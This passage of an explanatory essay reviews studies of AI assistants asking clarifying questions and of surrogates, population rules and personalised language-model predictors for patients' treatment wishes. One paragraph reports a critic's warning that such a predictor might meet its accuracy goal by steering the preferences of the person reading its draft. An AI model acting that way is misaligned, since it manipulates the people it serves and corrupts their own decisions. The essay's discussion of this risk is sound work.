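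The researchers also told the models to consider before every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences. This didn't reliably help. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-70B, asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 96% to 23%.

The models date from 2025 or earlier. The users were again simulated, and were told to reveal the last kind of preference only if the assistant mentioned the relevant feature, so the scores don't show how often real shoppers discover preferences this way. When they do, the assistant can learn more by showing them a few options than by asking what they want.

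### Clarification with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues tested clarifying questions with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, described it to an assistant, and answered up to 15 questions before the assistant wrote a description for an image generator. The aim was for the generated image to match the photograph, and the researchers offered a bonus for doing well.

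They had trained one version of the assistant on descriptions of photographs with some details removed. It questioned a simulated user who knew the missing details, and its reward was the share of them it recovered. When allowed one question per missing detail, it recovered 78.2%, compared with 27.7% for the untrained version. Without questions, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its ability to guess.

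| With real people, average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant got closer matches in less time, though people had to read and write more. The gains in similarity were small for both versions, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. In simulations where the trained assistant could decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early, so learning what to ask apparently didn't teach it when it had asked enough.

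Robots can ask people to compare two actions, which is usually easier than demonstrating the right one. In active preference learning, the robot chooses each comparison based on what it expects the answer to reveal. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to a robot arm that learns from imperfect demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. The robot keeps what it learned about features the teacher handled well, such as distance from the laptop, and discards its estimates for features she neglected, such as distance from a person. It also assumes that she doesn't care about irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table.

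The robot then picks the comparison that should remove the most uncertainty about her preferences. This could waste questions, like the one about where Ana will drink her coffee, but the robot rarely asks about the apple because it has little uncertainty left there. In simulations, the robot performed an average of 13% better after five comparisons than with the standard method. A study with 12 people also found a clear improvement, but the researchers told the participants what the robot should care about and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

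### The limits of asking

Asking someone a question interrupts her, and how disruptive that is depends on what else needs her attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several AI agents. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask her for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact an agent needs is in its records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds 30% of the time. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance of succeeding, and after two it has a 14% chance, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. An agent with other work to do may be wise to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. But its question may delay another agent's, so the best order depends on all the questions waiting for that person.

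In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the agents reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules. The researchers assumed the costs of notifying her, answering and waiting rather than measuring them in people. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies limits on how often an assistant may interrupt, annotators rated how burdensome simulated conversations were. The photograph experiment gives some direct evidence that people have little patience for questions. Participants could answer up to 15 and expected a bonus for a close match, yet in at least half of the rounds they answered three or fewer.

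A second problem is that people may not know what they want. The best evidence still comes from the experiments on gambles, in which people's apparent preferences depended on whether they chose a bet or priced it. The newer studies of clarification mostly avoid the problem because the people matching photographs had the target in front of them, and the people teaching the robot had a list of its goals.

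The wording of a question can also change the answer. For half of the comparisons in their study, Merker and colleagues told participants which feature the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. This improved the robot's learning and made the comparisons easier, but one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give that feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of this instruction peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. If people consider only the cup's distance from a person, their answers can't show how much that distance matters to them compared with keeping the cup upright.

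Asking can even make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendations. Everyone received three sets of recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week.

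The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, if the assistant had asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they were less likely to notice that the installation would be late.

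The value of a question should therefore include its effect on later corrections. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a recommendation contains a mistake that would leave the user worse off by 10, and that asking a question lowers her chance of noticing it from 60% to 40%. The question then leaves her worse off by another 0.4 on average. This wouldn't change the decision in the first example, where the mistake was permanent and asking was better by 2, but it could rule out a question that was barely worth asking.

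## Deciding for patients who cannot be asked

A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't ask what the patient wants, unlike the assistants in the clarification studies, which could ask whenever the answer seemed worth the interruption. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Doctors saved her life, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

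Nobody can ask S what she wants or leave the decision to her, and there is no neutral option. Continuing to feed her may keep her alive against her wishes, while stopping will let her die, perhaps also against her wishes. Less extreme cases are common. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 47% of patients aged 65 or over needed someone else to take part in their treatment decisions two days after entering hospital.

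### Substituted judgement and best interests

People can settle some of these questions in an advance directive, which records the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Most people never write one, and a directive may not cover what eventually happens. Doctors then turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named or the next of kin.

Under substituted judgement, the surrogate chooses as the patient would have chosen. Howard and colleagues quote a classic text's instruction to imagine the patient waking "for a few moments" and making the decision herself. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient, even if she might have chosen something else. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney write in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019) that American surrogates have to follow substituted judgement,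 while British ones consider both the patient's wishes and her best interests.

The two standards can conflict. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness has always refused blood transfusions. A surrogate who follows substituted judgement will refuse one for him, whereas a surrogate who measures his interests by his chance of survival will accept it.

### How well surrogates predict

A systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Patients said whether they would want a particular treatment in a hypothetical scenario, and their surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers.

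Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler give an example in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). A stroke has left you in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months you seem unlikely to wake up. Would you want doctors to try to revive you if your heart stopped?

Surrogates predicted 68% of patients' answers correctly. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

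Eyal and colleagues found that people predicted their partners much better after questioning them, but only on the statements they had asked about. This may explain why discussion didn't help. A relative who once heard the patient say that she would hate to end up on machines may still not know whether the patient would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

Later evidence is mixed. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of decisions involving dementia or other cognitive impairment and found that surrogates' predictions had a median accuracy of 71%. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from one study of 14 patient-surrogate pairs. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. In a 2008 study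 of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

### What the scenarios can't test

These studies compare the surrogate's prediction with what the patient says about a situation she has probably never been in. Nobody can find out what she would want once she is in it. Her answer may also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a surrogate who remembered the patient's answer perfectly would sometimes be out of date.

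A patient's answer may also rest on a mistake. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A surrogate who predicts such an answer is counted as correct, even though the patient might have answered differently if she had known the odds.

Real decisions may go worse than hypothetical ones because, as Shalowitz and colleagues point out, relatives make them under stress and in grief. Surrogates also don't always choose what they predict the patient would choose. Batteux and colleagues asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness. Without treatment the patient would die, and failed treatment would leave the patient bedbound or unaware. The chance of success ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants decided for themselves and for their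 partner, and predicted what their partner would decide.

On average, participants predicted that their partner would make much the same choices as they would. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of success about 5 percentage points lower than they thought their partner would require. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Predicting a patient's preferences more accurately won't change the decision of a surrogate who isn't trying to follow them.

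### Predicting from what most people want

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the patient except her medical situation. It predicts that she will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. They based the rule on surveys of the American public. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

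The researchers applied the rule to the life-saving treatments in the earlier studies for which they had enough data. It predicted 78.5% of patients' answers correctly, and surrogates predicted 78.4% correctly on the same questions. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, had already found that predicting the most common answer worked as well as asking the surrogates the patients had chosen, in a study of 401 outpatients aged 65 or over.

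Surrogates therefore don't seem to gain much accuracy from knowing the patient. But two methods can be equally accurate and make very different mistakes. Suppose that 78 of 100 coma patients would refuse treatment and 22 would want it:

| Method | Right about the 78 who would refuse | Right about the 22 who would want treatment | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: assume everyone refuses | 78 | 0 | 78 |
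| Surrogates | 64 | 14 | 78 |

The rule is wrong about every patient in the minority. This would be especially unfair if most of them belonged to the same religious or ethnic group. Shalowitz and colleagues accept that such groups often have different preferences, and hope that better data would allow the rule to account for this.

In this example, the two methods work better together. Before anyone talks to the surrogate, the chance that a patient wants treatment is 22%. If the surrogate says the patient would want it, the chance rises to 50%, because surrogates say this about 14 patients who want treatment and 14 who don't. If the surrogate says the patient would refuse, the chance falls to 11%. A doctor who relied only on the surrogate would be too confident when the surrogate says the patient would want treatment.

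*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested more detailed predictors on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation more accurately than the person's partner did, with the best reaching 70.6%. As with the digital twins, the figure may be high partly because most people gave the same answer.

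### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, which they call P4, partly to answer the complaint that population data contain nothing about the patient's own values. They would further train a large language model on material by or about her, such as emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires and choices between hypothetical treatments. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that S would want to continue artificial feeding, even if most women of her age and background wouldn't.

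*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full prototype was still in development. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early version that agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This result is hard to judge without a comparison with surrogates or with the most common answer.

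Other evidence on language models is mixed. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of people's choices between treatments from a sample of their other answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's moral choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. Those 20 choices clearly contained useful information about the person, because a small neural network fitted to them was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to decide.

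Earp and colleagues put more weight on a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and used the transcripts to simulate them. On a social survey, the simulations matched people's answers about 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The simulations' accuracy was therefore below 85%. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for instance, the simulations would have matched 68% of people's answers.

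### Is a prediction enough?

The main argument for predictors is that if they were more accurate than surrogates, more patients would get the treatment they would have chosen. Predictors might also make things easier for families. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Predictors could also help when a patient has nobody to speak for them.

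Critics object that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than accurately guessing what they would choose. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using population-based predictors to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of his race reoffend. A personalised predictor partly avoids this problem, but a prediction based on S's emails still isn't a decision she made, and she may never have thought about artificial feeding.

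But the same is true of her husband's guess, and substituted judgement already relies on guesses like his. The objection therefore gives no clear reason to prefer a less accurate surrogate. Earp and colleagues also discuss having the predictor draft an advance directive while the person is still well. She could then correct and approve it, which would make the decision hers and largely answer the objection.

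Sharadin warns that a system built only to predict accurately can also succeed by making people's preferences easier to predict. It couldn't do this to an unconscious patient, but a predictor used this way might influence someone who is reading its draft. That person might also approve the draft without checking it properly, as people did with the recommendations in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

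The data may also misrepresent patients, because people often present a flattering version of themselves on social media, and a joke or an angry message may reveal little about their considered values. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could instead use interviews, questionnaires and medical records, with the patient's permission where possible. They add that people may also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care with their families.

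Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's records show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them and don't need a prediction, and that if they don't, the model relies on patterns in other people's text while its output appears to represent her wishes. Training also removes the context of her statements, such as whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago she spoke. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and source, for the family and doctors to interpret.

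The search tool seems a good idea, particularly because a language model can produce a convincing reason that has no basis in the records. But the dilemma leaves out records that contain useful evidence without a direct answer. Suppose a woman has answered 20 questions about trading length of life against independence, but none about a feeding tube. Her family can't look up the answer, yet her choices may still help predict it, as choices did for the neural network in the kidney study. The search tool would also leave the interpretation to surrogates, who may not be good at it.

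Sharadin doubts that a model trained to predict text will be good at predicting medical choices, and points out that small changes in a question's wording can alter the model's answer. Earp and colleagues agree that the wording matters, but think researchers should build the predictors and test them. Testing seems the right way to settle whether they are accurate.

Researchers must also decide what a predictor should predict. A post on a BMJ blog describes a group that set out to build one for resuscitation and soon had to choose between predicting the decision on the patient's record and the one she would have wanted. Earp and colleagues give the example of a man whose fear of needles made him refuse drugs he needed. They think a predictor should follow his deeper values and recommend the drugs. That is a reasonable aim, but researchers can't test whether a predictor achieves it by comparing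 its predictions with what patients say they would choose. They would have to separate a patient's preferences from his mistakes, which they can't do from choices alone.

### What patients and families want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

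An earlier survey had found that most patients would support predictors on the same condition. But patients thought their own preferences should determine how the predictors were used, while surrogates thought the decision was theirs. Howard and colleagues also report that most patients want their loved ones to make the decisions if they can't. A patient could therefore reasonably prefer her husband to decide even if she knew a computer would predict her choices better.

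### Acting on a 68% prediction

S's doctors have to either continue feeding her or stop, even with an error rate of one in three, so it is more useful to compare surrogates with the available alternatives on the same questions. The scores of around 70% for GPT-4 and the Swiss models don't show that either would beat the surrogates in the 2006 review, because the questions were different. The Swiss models were more accurate than the partners of the people in the same survey, while the simple population rule only matched surrogates.

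The best procedure also depends on the standard. If all that matters is giving patients the treatment they would have chosen, a sufficiently accurate predictor could replace the surrogate. If it also matters who decides, the surrogate should decide and treat the prediction as evidence. Under the best-interests standard, what the patient would have chosen is only one consideration. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could help there too.

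Even with a reliable prediction, doctors need to consider how bad each mistake would be, because one may be worse than the other. Suppose the best available estimate is a 68% chance that S would refuse further feeding. If feeding her against her wishes for another month would be a loss of 10, and letting her die against her wishes would be a loss of 30, then continuing has an expected loss of 6.8 and stopping has one of 9.6. With these losses, the doctors should continue for now, although she would probably have refused, and stop only if the chance that she would refuse is above 75%. If being kept alive in this state would have horrified her, the first loss would be larger, and 68% could be enough to justify stopping.
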